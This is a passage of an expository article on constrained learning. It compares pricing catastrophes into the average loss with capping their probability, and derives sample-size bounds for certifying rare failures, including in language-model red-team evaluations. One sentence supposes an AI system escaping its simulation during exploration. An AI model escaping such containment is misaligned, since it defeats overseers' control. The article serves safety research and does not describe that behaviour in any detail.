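# Bounding the probability of catastrophe separately from ordinary loss in constrained learning

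## Ordinary loss, catastrophic events and two ways to combine them

Constrained learning trains systems to do well on average while keeping some other quantity within a stated limit. Most machine learning minimizes a single number, the average loss. A designer who worries about rare disasters can keep that single number and count every disaster as an enormous loss, or can measure the frequency of disaster separately and put a ceiling on it. Statisticians worked with such ceilings in the 1930s and industrial planners in the 1950s, and AI safety researchers have since adopted them for systems whose worst actions would be far worse than their usual mistakes.

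For example, an automated system might read a record of each patient's weight, age, kidney function and other medicines, and output a drug dose in milligrams. Nearly all its errors are doses slightly too high or too low, but very rarely it may output one that kills the patient.

### The quantities

We write h for the dosing system and z for one case, which consists of a patient's record and whatever a reviewer needs to judge the dose afterwards. The *ordinary loss* ℓ(h, z) measures the error on that case, from 0 (the dose a specialist would have chosen) to 1 (the largest error on the scale). The *catastrophe indicator* K(h, z) is 1 if the dose is lethal and 0 otherwise.

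Both quantities describe one patient. Describing the system as a whole requires a distribution D, which specifies how often each kind of case occurs. The system's risk is its average loss over D, R(h) = E[ℓ(h, z)]. The average of the indicator over D is the *catastrophe probability*, p(h) = E[K(h, z)], because the average of zeros and ones is the share of ones. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers the same quantity for AI models in general. A "catastrophe detector" inspects each output of a model, and the goal is to estimate the probability that the detector fires on inputs from a given distribution. In both settings, p depends on both the system and the distribution, so moving the dosing system to a hospital with more kidney patients can change p even if the code stays the same.

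### A price or a cap

The one-number approach puts a price C on a catastrophe and adds it to the everyday error. The *combined loss* on a case is ℓ(h, z) + C·K(h, z), and the learner looks for the system with the smallest average:

minimize R(h) + C·p(h).

If C = 1,000,000 for the dosing system, the *loss range* (the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss) grows from 1 to 1,000,001. This affects how many samples a statistical guarantee needs.

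Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse*, used a penalty for catastrophe in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error. Their agents kept returning to catastrophic states after forgetting them. To address this, they trained a second model to predict the probability of imminent catastrophe and used its output as a penalty in the agent's learning objective.

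The two-number approach leaves the everyday error alone and adds a condition:

minimize R(h) subject to p(h) ≤ α.

The *limit* α is the largest catastrophe probability the constraint allows. For the dosing system, α = 0.0001, or one lethal dose in 10,000 patients.

These two problems can have different answers. Suppose system A has an average ordinary loss of 0.05 and a catastrophe probability of 0.00009, while system B has 0.20 and 0.00001. Both meet the limit of 0.0001, so the capped problem selects A, which makes smaller everyday errors. The average combined loss is 90.05 for A and 10.20 for B, so the priced problem selects B. Everyday accuracy hardly matters at this price, because ordinary loss can differ by at most 1 between two systems, and a difference in p of more than one in a million outweighs that. The capped problem does not reward lowering p further once it is under 0.0001, but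 it excludes every system above the limit. A third system with an ordinary loss of 0.03 and p = 0.0002 would be excluded, however good its everyday doses are.

Algorithms for the capped problem often solve it by way of a penalized one. They minimize R(h) + λ(p(h) − α) and adjust the *multiplier* λ, which sets the penalty for breaking the constraint, until the constraint holds. The algorithm computes λ, whereas someone has to choose C beforehand.

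### Future patients and unlucky data

A developer doesn't know D and has to infer R and p from a finite collection of past cases, so any guarantee about p comes with a second small number, the *confidence parameter* δ. People easily confuse δ with α because both are probabilities of something going wrong.

α is about future patients. If a hospital network doses 200,000 people a year and the system sits exactly at the limit, the network should expect about 20 lethal doses a year. δ is about the data. By bad luck, the developer's collection may contain none of the patients for whom the system is dangerous, and the system will then look safer than it is. Suppose that 100 developers each collect their own data and apply the same procedure, with a guarantee that p ≤ α at δ = 0.05. Up to about five of them should expect to hold a system that breaks the limit, and they have no way of telling from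 their own data that they are the unlucky ones. For those five the guarantee is silent about how large p is. It may be slightly above 0.0001 or a hundred times above. A smaller δ makes such bad luck rarer, and the number of deaths that the limit tolerates stays where it was.

The standard definition sets separate conditions for ordinary loss and catastrophic events. *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) calls a class of systems PACC learnable if, for every margin of error ε, every δ and every set of underlying distributions, some finite number of samples is enough to obtain a system that, with probability 1 − δ, is both approximately optimal and approximately feasible, where "feasible" means that it satisfies the constraints. The limit α is part of the feasibility condition and concerns the distribution of cases, while δ applies to the whole guarantee and concerns the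 draw of the sample. The definition needs both conditions because a system with nearly the lowest possible ordinary loss may still break the limit.

Guarantees of this type assume *independent sampling*, which means that each case in the data comes from D and no case influences which case comes next. Ten records of the same patient are not ten independent cases. If the cases are independent, the average over a large sample is close to the true average for any one system fixed in advance. This closeness is harder to guarantee in learning, because the developer uses the data to choose among many systems, and the choice favours systems that happened to do well on those cases. *Generalization* is how far performance on the sample carries over to D.

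A richer class of candidate systems is more likely to contain one that fits the data by luck. The usual measure of richness for yes-or-no rules is the *VC dimension* (short for Vapnik–Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. For example, suppose each rule flags patients whose kidney function is below some threshold. A single patient can be flagged or cleared, depending on the threshold. But with two patients, no threshold flags the one with better kidney function and clears the other, so the VC dimension is 1. Each dosing system also defines a yes-or-no rule for whether it would be lethal to a given patient, and the VC dimension of these rules appears in the bounds on p.

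### Average cost, event probability, every single case

"The system satisfies a safety constraint" can mean at least three things. An *expected-cost constraint* keeps the average of a numerical cost below a set level. A *chance constraint* keeps the probability of an event at or below α. A *pointwise constraint*, the subject of *Everywhere Learning* (2026), must hold in every case.

Suppose the cost is the number of milligrams by which a dose exceeds the safe maximum, an excess of 50 milligrams or more is lethal, and the average excess may be at most 0.1 milligrams. One system gives every patient 0.1 milligrams too much, which harms nobody. Another gives one patient in 1,000 a dose that is 100 milligrams too high, and everyone else a safe dose. Both have an average excess of 0.1 milligrams and so meet the limit, but the second kills patients ten times as often as α allows.

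*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a toy example in which an agent can go left, collecting one unit of reward and one unit of damage each time, or go right and stop. If total damage must never exceed 5, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so the damage is 5 in every episode. If only the *expected* damage must stay at or below c, the paper's optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. With c = 5 that probability is 5/6, and the average damage is again 5. But one episode in six ends with no damage, and about 13% end with more than 10, so a person facing a single episode can infer little about its damage from the fact that the average constraint holds.

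*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A limit on expected consumption still lets the battery run out on days when consumption is unusually high. A chance constraint limits how often that happens. Ruling it out requires something like the "almost surely" condition in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), under which total cost stays within its threshold with probability 1. For the dosing system, this means p = 0. Random testing alone can never establish that, because any finite number of tests without a catastrophe is also compatible with some very small positive p.

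When the cost is the catastrophe indicator itself, its average is the probability of catastrophe, p. An expected-cost constraint at level α is then the chance constraint, so theorems about average losses apply to the probability of catastrophe.

Over a sequence of decisions, the match is looser. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs a cost whose average implies a probability limit. For a limit α and T + 1 time steps, an unsafe state costs 1 − α/(T + 1) and a safe state costs −α/(T + 1). The total over an episode is the number of unsafe steps minus α. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most α, so the probability of *any* unsafe step is also at most α. The converse does not hold, because an episode with ten unsafe steps counts ten times in the average but only once in the probability. A policy can therefore respect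 the probability limit and still violate the cost constraint. The implication also requires every time step to count equally. If later steps count for less, as they commonly do in reinforcement learning, the probability may slightly exceed the limit unless the designer tightens the constraint.

Constraining an average instead of a probability can substantially reduce expected income. Atwood, Watts and colleagues (1988), in *Incorporating Safety-First Constraints in Linear Programming Production Models*, planned a vegetable farm to maximize expected income while capping the probability of earning less than a goal. They enforced the cap through a condition on the average shortfall, which is sufficient but stricter than necessary. With a goal of \$60,000 and a cap of 0.25, their method chose a plan with an expected income of \$66,002. The plan chosen without a risk constraint had an expected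 income of \$77,996 and missed the goal with probability 0.1667, so it also met the cap.

### Where the capped formulation comes from

The pattern of capping one kind of error and then minimizing another goes back to Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. They compared the two errors of a statistical test, rejecting a true hypothesis and accepting a false one, to Laplace's question of whether it is worse to convict an innocent man or to acquit a guilty one. They wrote that the answer depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, on the danger from released criminals, and on current ethical views, and they left the balance to the investigator. Once the investigator had fixed the rate of rejecting a true hypothesis, they sought the test with that rate that accepts a false hypothesis least often. They minimized a weighted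 difference of two probabilities with no constraint, then set the weight so that the first error rate came out at the required value, which is the multiplier device again. They noted that such a "rule of behaviour" limits how often one is wrong in the long run but does not establish whether a particular hypothesis is true.

The economist A. D. Roy brought disaster probabilities into investment in 1952 with his "safety-first" rule. As Atwood and colleagues describe it, the rule minimizes the probability of income falling below a critical level. *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events* (Chiu, Wong and Li, 2012) likewise puts the disaster probability in the objective and the requirement on expected wealth in the constraints. Lester Telser proposed a different rule, often called by the same name, that maximizes expected income subject to a cap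 on the disaster probability, which matches "minimize R subject to p ≤ α".

The general method and its name come from *Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes and Cooper, 1959). It was developed for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which had to schedule production and storage of heating oil for a demand that depended on the weather. According to *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* (Charnes, Cooper and colleagues, 1972), the first model was a game against nature, in which the plan had to withstand the worst that nature could do. They dropped it because the "clairvoyant malevolence" it ascribed to nature did not suit the weather, and because the company had several times been unable to meet all demand, as its policy required. They wanted a policy that would hold "almost all, but not all, the time", which a chance constraint can express.

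Charnes and colleagues also separate individual from joint chance constraints, which matters when a patient could die from more than one cause. If fatal overdoses and fatal drug interactions each have their own cap of 0.0001, the probability that at least one happens may reach 0.0002. A joint constraint caps this combined probability.

### Christiano's model

In *Learning with catastrophes* (2016, reposted in 2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano adapted the two-number idea to learning agents. An agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of the agent's observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, an oracle, such as a human analyst, can judge whether any transcript is catastrophic, but in deployment there is no time to consult it. Christiano scores a learner by its probability of catastrophic failure and by its total reward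 assuming no such failure. In the batch version, where training precedes deployment, only catastrophes during deployment count.

Christiano defines a catastrophe as something we are unwilling to let happen even once, so the ideal is the pointwise constraint, even though the score is a probability. The oracle can judge transcripts that never occurred, so a developer need not wait for random sampling to produce a rare case. In principle, one could search every possible environment for a transcript in which the agent fails, add it to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until the search finds no more failures. This converges for a competent learner, but the search is exponentially large. Christiano suggests replacing the search with an adversary, a second agent trained to produce situations in which the first one fails, but does not think this would be enough alone.

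The model assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, whatever nature does. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, called this assumption somewhat strong. If the environment can do anything computable and the oracle's label depends only on outcomes, then for every outcome the oracle would label catastrophic, some environment produces it no matter how the agent acts, so no policy is safe. Another commenter, rmoehn, pointed out that the label from Christiano's oracle depends on actions as well as observations, and that the oracle should mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations it could fairly be expected to handle. Shah replied that this weakens the goal from avoiding all catastrophes to avoiding those that someone could have foreseen, and that the post should have listed this as a property the oracle needs,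 and rmoehn agreed.

Shah's point applies to the dosing system. Some patients will die whatever dose they receive, and some records will contain a wrong weight that no one could have spotted. If the indicator equals 1 whenever a patient dies after treatment, p may exceed 0.0001 for every system, in which case the capped problem has no solution. If it equals 1 only when the dose was lethal judged by the information in the record, a solution may exist, but deaths caused by wrong weights no longer count towards p.

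## What a very large cost does to a statistical bound

Once reviewers have settled which doses count as lethal, a developer can use past cases to bound how often the system gives them. The number of cases needed depends on whether the developer bounds the combined loss or its two parts separately, how precise the answer has to be, and which inequality the developer uses to derive the guarantee from the sample. For the dosing system, the number ranges from about 37,000 to more than a trillion. These figures assume one system, fixed before the developer looks at the data. Choosing among many candidates on the same data requires more cases.

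### Hoeffding's inequality

The standard tool for a loss with known limits comes from the statistician Wassily Hoeffding. In *Probability Inequalities for sums of Bounded Random Variables* (1963, reprinted in 1994), Hoeffding bounded the chance that a sum of independent variables exceeds its expected value by a given amount. The bounds depend only on the endpoints of the variables' ranges. For n independent cases whose losses lie in an interval of length B (the loss range), the inequality is

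Pr(true average − sample average ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²/B²).

Here t is the accuracy, the largest gap the developer will accept between the sample and the truth. This version covers only the dangerous direction, in which the system looks better on the sample than it really is. To find the necessary n, set the right-hand side equal to δ and take logarithms, which gives 2nt²/B² = ln(1/δ), and rearrange:

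n = B² ln(1/δ)/(2t²).

Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, does the same for losses between 0 and 1, and points out that fixing any two of n, accuracy and confidence determines the third. Because n grows in proportion to ln(1/δ), lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 6.9 and little more than doubles n. Range and accuracy have a larger effect because they are squared, so doubling the range or halving t quadruples n.

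For ordinary loss alone, B = 1. With t = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 15,000 cases. The combined loss runs from 0 to 1,000,001, so B is practically equal to C, and

n = C² ln(1/δ)/(2t²).

With C = 1,000,000, t = 1 and δ = 0.05, n is about 1.5 trillion cases. A hospital network that doses 200,000 people a year would need 7.5 million years to collect that many. An accuracy of 1 is also crude, because it equals the whole range of the ordinary loss. Even after 1.5 trillion cases, the developer could not tell from the bound whether the average ordinary loss is 0.05 or 0.20. Estimating the combined loss to within 0.01 would take 10,000 times as many cases.

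### Why rescaling does not help

Many theorems cover losses between 0 and 1, so it is tempting to divide the combined loss by C and apply them. The range is then 1, as the theorem requires. But every average has shrunk by the same factor, and a gap of 1 in the original loss is now a gap of 0.000001. The formula gives

n = ln(1/δ)/(2 × 0.000001²),

which is 1.5 trillion again. Only the ratio B/t matters, and dividing by C leaves it alone.

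Rescaling the loss to lie between 0 and 1 can make a poor accuracy look good. An accuracy of 0.01 on the rescaled loss is an accuracy of 10,000 on the original one. Since each death costs 1,000,000, this allows one extra death per 100 patients.

The catastrophe indicator also has a range of 1, but for the same reason this alone does not reduce the number of cases needed. A developer who uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound p to within one in a million still needs 1.5 trillion cases.

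That figure is far larger than one would expect. A system that kills one patient in a million will probably kill someone within a few million cases, so a few million cases without a death ought to be good evidence that the death rate is lower than that. Hoeffding's inequality gives a larger number because it has to hold for every loss within the range, including one that is 0 for half the patients and C for the other half. That loss has a variance of C²/4, or 250 billion. For a system that kills one patient in a million, the variance of the catastrophe cost is about C²p, or one million, which is 250,000 times smaller.

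### Cases without a failure

A bound designed for rare yes-or-no events avoids this waste. Suppose the true catastrophe probability is p and the cases are independent. One case passes without a lethal dose with probability 1 − p, and n cases in a row pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were above the limit α, this probability would be less than (1 − α)ⁿ. The developer therefore chooses n large enough that

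(1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

A system that breaks the limit then has a probability of at most δ of getting through all n cases without a failure. Because 1 − α is never more than e^(−α), it is enough that e^(−αn) ≤ δ, or n ≥ ln(1/δ)/α. Read the other way round, n cases without a failure give the *zero-failure bound*:

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, with confidence 1 − δ.

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, derives the bound this way for a classifier's error rate on fresh test examples. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to Clopper and Pearson in 1934 and to Hanley and Lippman-Hand in 1983. Doctors call the bound the rule of three, because ln(1/0.05) is about 3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, told surgeons to remember the rule whenever the literature reports a complication rate of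 zero. If none of 300 patients had the complication, its true rate may still be as high as 1%.

The number of cases grows in proportion to 1/α, so a limit ten times smaller requires ten times as many cases. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to safety tests of language models, where a failure is a harmful answer to a test prompt. To keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers below 5%, a tester needs 299 prompts if the true harm rate is 1%, 2,995 if it is 0.1% and 29,956 if it is 0.01%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 such prompts, is large enough for a harm rate of 1%. At 0.01%, a model would answer all 520 without a harmful answer about 95% of the time. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) gives about three billion as the number of runs without a failure needed to show that a program fails at most once in a billion runs.

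A common shortcut is to report the sample average plus or minus two standard deviations, as if errors followed a bell curve. This fails when no errors occurred, because the average and the standard deviation are both zero, so the interval has no width and the system appears perfect. Langford objects that no finite test can justify such an interval.

### How the two inequalities are related

Both bounds follow from a single inequality for averages of variables between 0 and 1. Let p̂ be the observed frequency of failures. Seldin gives the *kl inequality*, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

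kl(p̂‖p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n, where kl(p̂‖p) = p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p)).

The left-hand side, kl(p̂‖p), measures how badly a true rate of p fits an observed rate of p̂. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they move apart. If there were no failures, p̂ = 0 and it reduces to −ln(1 − p), which gives the zero-failure bound. Replacing kl(p̂‖p) with the simpler 2(p − p̂)², which is never larger, gives Hoeffding's inequality.

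The simpler Hoeffding-type bound is only slightly looser when failures are common. In Langford's example, a rain forecast was wrong on 38 of 100 days. An exact calculation puts the true error rate between 0.30 and 0.47, and the Hoeffding-type formula puts it between 0.26 and 0.50. The simpler bound is much looser when the failure rate is near zero. For p̂ = 0 and p = 0.0001, −ln(1 − p) is about 0.0001, while 2p² is 0.00000002. This is 5,000 times smaller, so the simpler bound needs 5,000 times as many cases.

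### The sample sizes compared

Suppose the developer wants guarantees on both quantities, with a total failure probability of at most 0.05. The simplest way is to allow each guarantee a failure probability of δ = 0.025. The chance that at least one fails is then at most 0.05, even though both use data from the same patients. For this δ, ln(1/δ) is about 3.69.

Estimating the ordinary loss to within 0.01 with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 18,400 cases. Showing that p ≤ 0.0001 with the zero-failure bound takes about 36,900 cases, none of them with a lethal dose. The same cases can be used for both, so 36,900 are enough, provided reviewers check every dose for lethality. Using Hoeffding's inequality for p as well would require about 184 million cases, again with no lethal doses.

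Measuring catastrophe separately explains only part of the difference between 36,900 and 1.5 trillion cases, because the two figures are for different guarantees. The 1.5 trillion cases are enough to bound the average combined loss to within 1. The 36,900 cases show only that p is at most 0.0001, so if each death counts as a loss of 1,000,000, the expected loss from catastrophe may still be 100. Reducing that limit to 1 requires showing that p ≤ 0.000001, which takes about 3.7 million cases without a failure. The table gives the number of failure-free cases needed for both limits on p at δ = 0.025.

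| Claim about p | Largest expected catastrophe cost | Hoeffding's inequality | Zero-failure bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ≤ 0.0001 | 100 | 184 million | 36,900 |
| p ≤ 0.000001 | 1 | 1.84 trillion | 3.7 million |

The drop from 1.84 trillion to 36,900 is a factor of 50 million. Changing the inequality while keeping the stricter limit accounts for a factor of 500,000. Relaxing the limit, the only step that weakens the requirement, then accounts for the remaining factor of 100.

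A developer who keeps the single combined loss can have most of the saving from the better inequality too. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, use the variance observed in the sample. In the form Seldin gives, rescaled to a range of B and with V for the sample variance, the true average exceeds the sample average by at most

√(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7B ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1)).

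The range is no longer squared, and its term shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If the sample contains no lethal dose, V is at most about 1/4, so the first term is negligible for large n. With B = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05, about 8.6 million cases reduce the total to 1. Hoeffding's inequality requires 174,000 times as many cases for the same combined loss, accuracy and confidence.

Seldin also describes a method by Wu and colleagues, the *split-kl inequality*, that comes closer to bounding catastrophe separately. It writes a variable with several possible values as a weighted sum of 0/1 variables, bounds each of those with the kl inequality, and combines the results. A developer can similarly bound R and p separately, then add C times the bound on p to the bound on R. After 3.7 million cases without a lethal dose, the true combined loss is at most about 1 above the sample average. The developer can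 therefore keep the combined loss as the objective and still use separate bounds to estimate it.

### When a few tests fail

The zero-failure bound says nothing once a lethal dose turns up. The exact method for that case, which goes back to Clopper and Pearson, uses the binomial distribution. With k failures in n cases, the upper bound on p is the largest value at which k or fewer failures would still have a probability of at least δ. For the dosing system's limit of 0.0001, or 100 deaths per million, and δ = 0.025, this gives the following sample sizes:

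| Lethal doses found | Cases needed to show p ≤ 0.0001 | Observed deaths per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36,900 | 0 |
| 1 | 55,700 | 18 |
| 2 | 72,200 | 28 |
| 5 | 116,700 | 43 |
| 10 | 183,900 | 54 |

The first failure increases the required sample by about half, and each later one adds less. The required sample becomes large mainly when the observed failure rate is close to the limit. *CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies reinforcement learning policies, finds the same pattern at a much looser limit. About 45 episodes without a failure show at 90% confidence that a policy fails at most 5% of the time, but the number needed grows rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches 5%. If the observed rate stays at the limit, no amount of testing will bring the upper bound below it.

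Seldin gives an approximation that makes the change visible:

p ≤ p̂ + √(2p̂ ln(1/δ)/n) + 2 ln(1/δ)/n.

The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n when there are no failures, because the square-root term is zero. If the failure rate is positive, that term eventually dominates, and halving the uncertainty takes four times as many cases.

A plan that allows no failures requires the fewest cases, but systems that meet the limit often fail it. A dosing system with p = 0.00005, half the limit, has only about a 16% chance of completing 36,900 cases without a lethal dose. To pass nine times out of ten, a system would need a catastrophe probability of about 1/35 of the limit. With 183,900 cases and up to ten lethal doses allowed, the system at half the limit passes about two times in three.

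The developer has to choose between such plans before testing starts. Suppose the plan allows no failures in 36,900 cases, but one lethal dose appears and the developer continues to 55,700. An unsafe system then has two chances to pass, at 36,900 and at 55,700, so its overall probability of passing can exceed 0.025. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) describes a test with a thin margin. Each trial passes only if a language model reads every event in a very long input correctly. With 299 flawless trials, the lower bound on the pass rate is 0.990031 at 95% confidence, just above the target of 0.99. One failure in 299 trials would lower the bound to about 0.984. Meeting the target with one failure takes 473 trials, and the paper also uses a follow-up sample of that size.

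### Testing where the danger is

All these figures assume that cases arrive in their natural proportions, so most of the testing effort goes into patients for whom the system is obviously safe. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* shows that a developer can run fewer tests by ruling such cases out by proof. If a proof covers everything except a region that contains a share w of all cases, failures can happen only in that region, and the number of tests needed falls by a factor of 1/w.

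Suppose a hard limit in the dosing software makes a lethal dose impossible for 99% of patients. To establish that p ≤ 0.0001 overall, the developer has to show that the rate of lethal doses is at most 0.01 among the remaining 1%. This takes about 369 of those patients, none of whom received a lethal dose. Finding them may still require searching 36,900 records, but a computer can do that, and the expensive reviewers only have to check 369.

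Usually no such proof exists, and the developer can at best guess where the danger lies. *Online Learning 2*, a post presenting an idea from the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor, works out how much such a guess can help. It uses a *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and learns about the arm it chose. For the dosing system, each arm could be a candidate dosing rule. The learner first explores in a phase where catastrophic choices do no harm, because they happen in a simulation or because humans only evaluate them. Then it commits to one arm for deployment.

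The post writes the payoff as R − C/τ, where R is the reward, C is the risk of catastrophe and τ is a small number called the risk tolerance. To keep C for the price of a catastrophe, we write r(x, i) for the reward of arm i on input x and k(x, i) for its risk. The payoff is then

r(x, i) − k(x, i)/τ,

so 1/τ is the price. The dosing system's price corresponds to τ = 0.000001. A follow-up post has in mind values around 10⁻²⁰.

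If rewards lie between 0 and b, payoffs range from −1/τ to b. A standard algorithm that finds an arm within ε of the best one, with probability 1 − δ, needs a number of steps proportional to

K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε²,

where K is the number of arms. This is Hoeffding's formula again, with the range squared. At τ = 10⁻²⁰, the squared range is about 10⁴⁰.

### The capped surrogate

Taylor's idea has two parts. The learner looks for catastrophes where it suspects them, and it puts a ceiling on the penalty.

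Each arm has a *risk distribution* qᵢ, which describes the inputs on which that arm causes catastrophes. If 60% of a rule's lethal doses go to kidney patients, qᵢ gives kidney patients a weight of 60%. The learner does not know qᵢ but has a guess q̂ᵢ with "a grain of truth", meaning that the guess gives every input at least 1/a of its true weight, for some known constant a. With a = 10, the guess must give kidney patients a weight of at least 6%.

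The learner draws one input x from the deployment distribution D to measure reward and another input x′ from the guess to measure risk. Dangerous inputs are overrepresented in the guess, so it multiplies the risk on x′ by D(x′)/q̂ᵢ(x′), which makes the average come out at the arm's true catastrophe probability pᵢ. This correction is called *importance sampling*. Finally, it caps the penalty at a(b + ε). The resulting *surrogate* payoff is

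Sᵢ = r(x, i) − min{a(b + ε), D(x′)k(x′, i)/(q̂ᵢ(x′)τ)}.

Its range is b + a(b + ε), which no longer contains τ. With b = 1, ε = 0.01 and a = 10, the range is about 11, compared with about a million for the dosing system's original payoff. The number of steps is proportional to the square of the range, so it falls by a factor of about eight billion.

Capping penalties too low could easily make a dangerous arm look acceptable. Under the grain-of-truth condition, a sampled penalty never exceeds a·pᵢ/τ, where pᵢ/τ is the arm's true average penalty. For a dosing rule with pᵢ = 0.0000001, the average penalty is 0.1 and no sampled penalty exceeds 1. The ceiling of 10.1 therefore never applies, and the rule's average surrogate payoff equals its true payoff.

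If a rule has pᵢ = 0.0001 and an average penalty of 100, the ceiling lowers that average a great deal, but the same condition guarantees that the average capped penalty is still at least b + ε = 1.01. Since the reward is at most 1, the rule's surrogate payoff is at most −0.01. The post assumes that some arm carries no risk, and that arm scores at least 0. The dangerous rule is therefore at least ε behind the best, so it cannot count as being within less than ε of it.

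Any arm within ε of the best on the surrogate is therefore also within ε of the best on the original payoff. The order of the poor arms may change, since the ceiling can hide the difference between a rule that kills one patient in 10,000 and one that kills one in 100. This doesn't matter when the aim is to pick a single good arm.

### What the guess has to supply

A commenter on the post thought that repeatedly trying an arm to check that it is not catastrophic would give a similar result, and suspected that the sample size should grow with a rather than a². The reply was that the square was almost certainly unnecessary. However, repeated tries on ordinary inputs would take on the order of 1/τ samples, and the idea was meant to replace 1/τ with a.

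The assumption is strong. Suppose that for each patient record a rule's dose is either lethal or not. If the rule is lethal for anyone, the assumption requires the guess to put a total weight of at least 1/a on the records where it is lethal. With a = 10, each record drawn from the guess reveals a lethal dose with probability at least 0.1, so the probability that 36 draws reveal none is below 0.025 for such a rule. Thirty-six records without a lethal dose would then be evidence that p = 0, which no amount of ordinary random testing can support.

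Almost all of that evidence comes from the guess. If some lethal doses go to children whose weight was entered in pounds, and the guess leaves out such children, no finite a satisfies the condition. The learner could draw a million records from the guess without drawing one of these children's. The post calls the requirements "very tricky to meet" because the guess must contain a grain of truth for every arm and every input. The learner must also know the deployment distribution D, and exploration must be harmless, which it isn't if an AI system can escape from its simulation.

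The existence of an arm without risk is a further assumption, similar to the one Shah questioned in Christiano's model. According to the follow-up post, many AI systems could avoid catastrophe by doing nothing, but a self-driving car could not. A dosing system couldn't either, since giving no drug can also kill the patient.

### When an adversary chooses the cases

The follow-up post drops the fixed distribution and the separate exploration phase. At each of T steps, an adversary picks the rewards and risks after seeing the learner's probabilities for choosing each arm. A biased coin flip then determines whether the step is for exploration or deployment. In an exploration step, the learner observes the reward and the risk but earns nothing. In a deployment step, it earns the payoff without observing it.

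The surrogate here is simpler, r − min(k/τ, z), where the designer chooses the ceiling z. The ceiling is safe because the learner ideally explores with probability k/(τz), or with certainty if that exceeds 1. Whenever the penalty k/τ is above the ceiling, the step is therefore an exploration step, and the catastrophe cannot happen in deployment. Exploring at every step would be safe but useless, so the post counts both the exploration steps and the *regret*, which is the payoff lost compared with always using the best single arm.

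With suitable settings, both grow in proportion to T^(5/6), and neither depends on τ. As a share of all steps, they shrink slowly, in proportion to T^(−1/6). Ignoring constant factors, each share is 10% after a million steps and 1% after a trillion. The post describes the bound as loose and expresses hope for one closer to T^(2/3).

The sample size does not depend on τ, but what the learner must know beforehand does. The learner does not know the ideal exploration probabilities and relies on overestimates, whose total may exceed the ideal total by at most a constant factor. Suppose τ = 10⁻²⁰ and z = 10. An arm with a risk of 10⁻¹⁹ then needs exploration every time, and one with a risk of 10⁻²¹ needs it once in a hundred steps. Whoever supplies the estimates must be able to tell such risks apart, at least on average, and could not learn to do so from any feasible amount of sampling.

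Later work changes what the learner can do when it is unsure. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) let the learner ask a mentor a limited number of questions. They also replace the large negative payoff with the chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round, a number between 0 and 1, and maximize the product of these chances over all rounds. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) return to rewards with no lower limit and let the learner abstain instead of asking a mentor.

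## What theorems on constrained learning guarantee

The sample sizes that are enough for a system fixed in advance are not enough for one that training selects, because the sample may happen to leave out the patients the selected system would kill. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 candidate systems on the same 36,900 cases, and every candidate has a catastrophe probability just above the limit of 0.0001. Each has about a 2.5% chance of giving no lethal dose in the test, so on average 25 of them pass. The developer releases whichever of these has the smallest ordinary loss. That system exceeds the limit, even though the zero-failure bound is valid for each candidate taken alone.

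### Uniform convergence

The remedy is a sample large enough that no candidate is likely to look much safer than it is. For a finite list, the developer can divide δ among the candidates. With 1,000 candidates and a total δ of 0.025, each gets 0.000025, and the number of failure-free cases required rises from 36,900 to about 106,000. With a million candidates it is about 175,000, because the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

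Most classes of models are infinite, so there is no list to divide δ by. Learning theory uses a more general condition, *uniform convergence*. As *Everywhere Learning* defines it, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n cases,

|true average − sample average| ≤ ζ(n, δ) for every system in the class at once,

where the error ζ shrinks to zero as n grows. The words "at once" matter, because training may select exactly the system for which the two averages are far apart.

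Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, use a bound from Vladimir Vapnik's work on learning theory. For losses between 0 and 1 and a class of VC dimension d, it is

ζ(n, δ) = √((1 + ln(4(2n)^d/δ))/n).

The term (2n)^d replaces the number of candidates. An infinite class with a finite VC dimension can produce only a limited number of patterns of lethal and non-lethal doses on n patients, and systems that produce the same pattern count as one candidate when the developer uses the sample to estimate p. A similar argument applies to ordinary loss, using yes-or-no rules of the form "the loss on this case exceeds b". If the developer splits δ between the two bounds, the sample gives reliable estimates of both everyday errors and deaths, whichever system training selects.

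### The PACC theorem

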